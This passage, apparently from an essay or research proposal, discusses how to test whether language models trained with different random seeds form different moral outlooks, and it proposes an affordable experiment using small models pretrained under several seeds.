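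They should also check whether the verdicts change together, because average disagreement could be the same whether or not they do. If a network that permits harmless broken promises is no more likely than others to permit harmless lies, the seeds are changing verdicts independently, like the errors in Jordan's image classifiers. If the same networks permit both, along with other harmless wrongs, different seeds may be producing different moral outlooks. The two-weight network is an extreme example of the second pattern, because its verdict on one missing case always determines its verdict on the other.

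The most affordable version would vary the seed only in the last stage of training. Gomez and colleagues made their 60 models with hundreds of hours of processor time, which a university laboratory can afford, though larger models would need more. Pretraining a large model 30 times would cost far more. A team could instead take the small language models that van der Wal and colleagues have already pretrained under several seeds and give them all the same moral training. Small models may judge moral cases badly, but comparing them would at least show whether differences from pretraining remain after that training.
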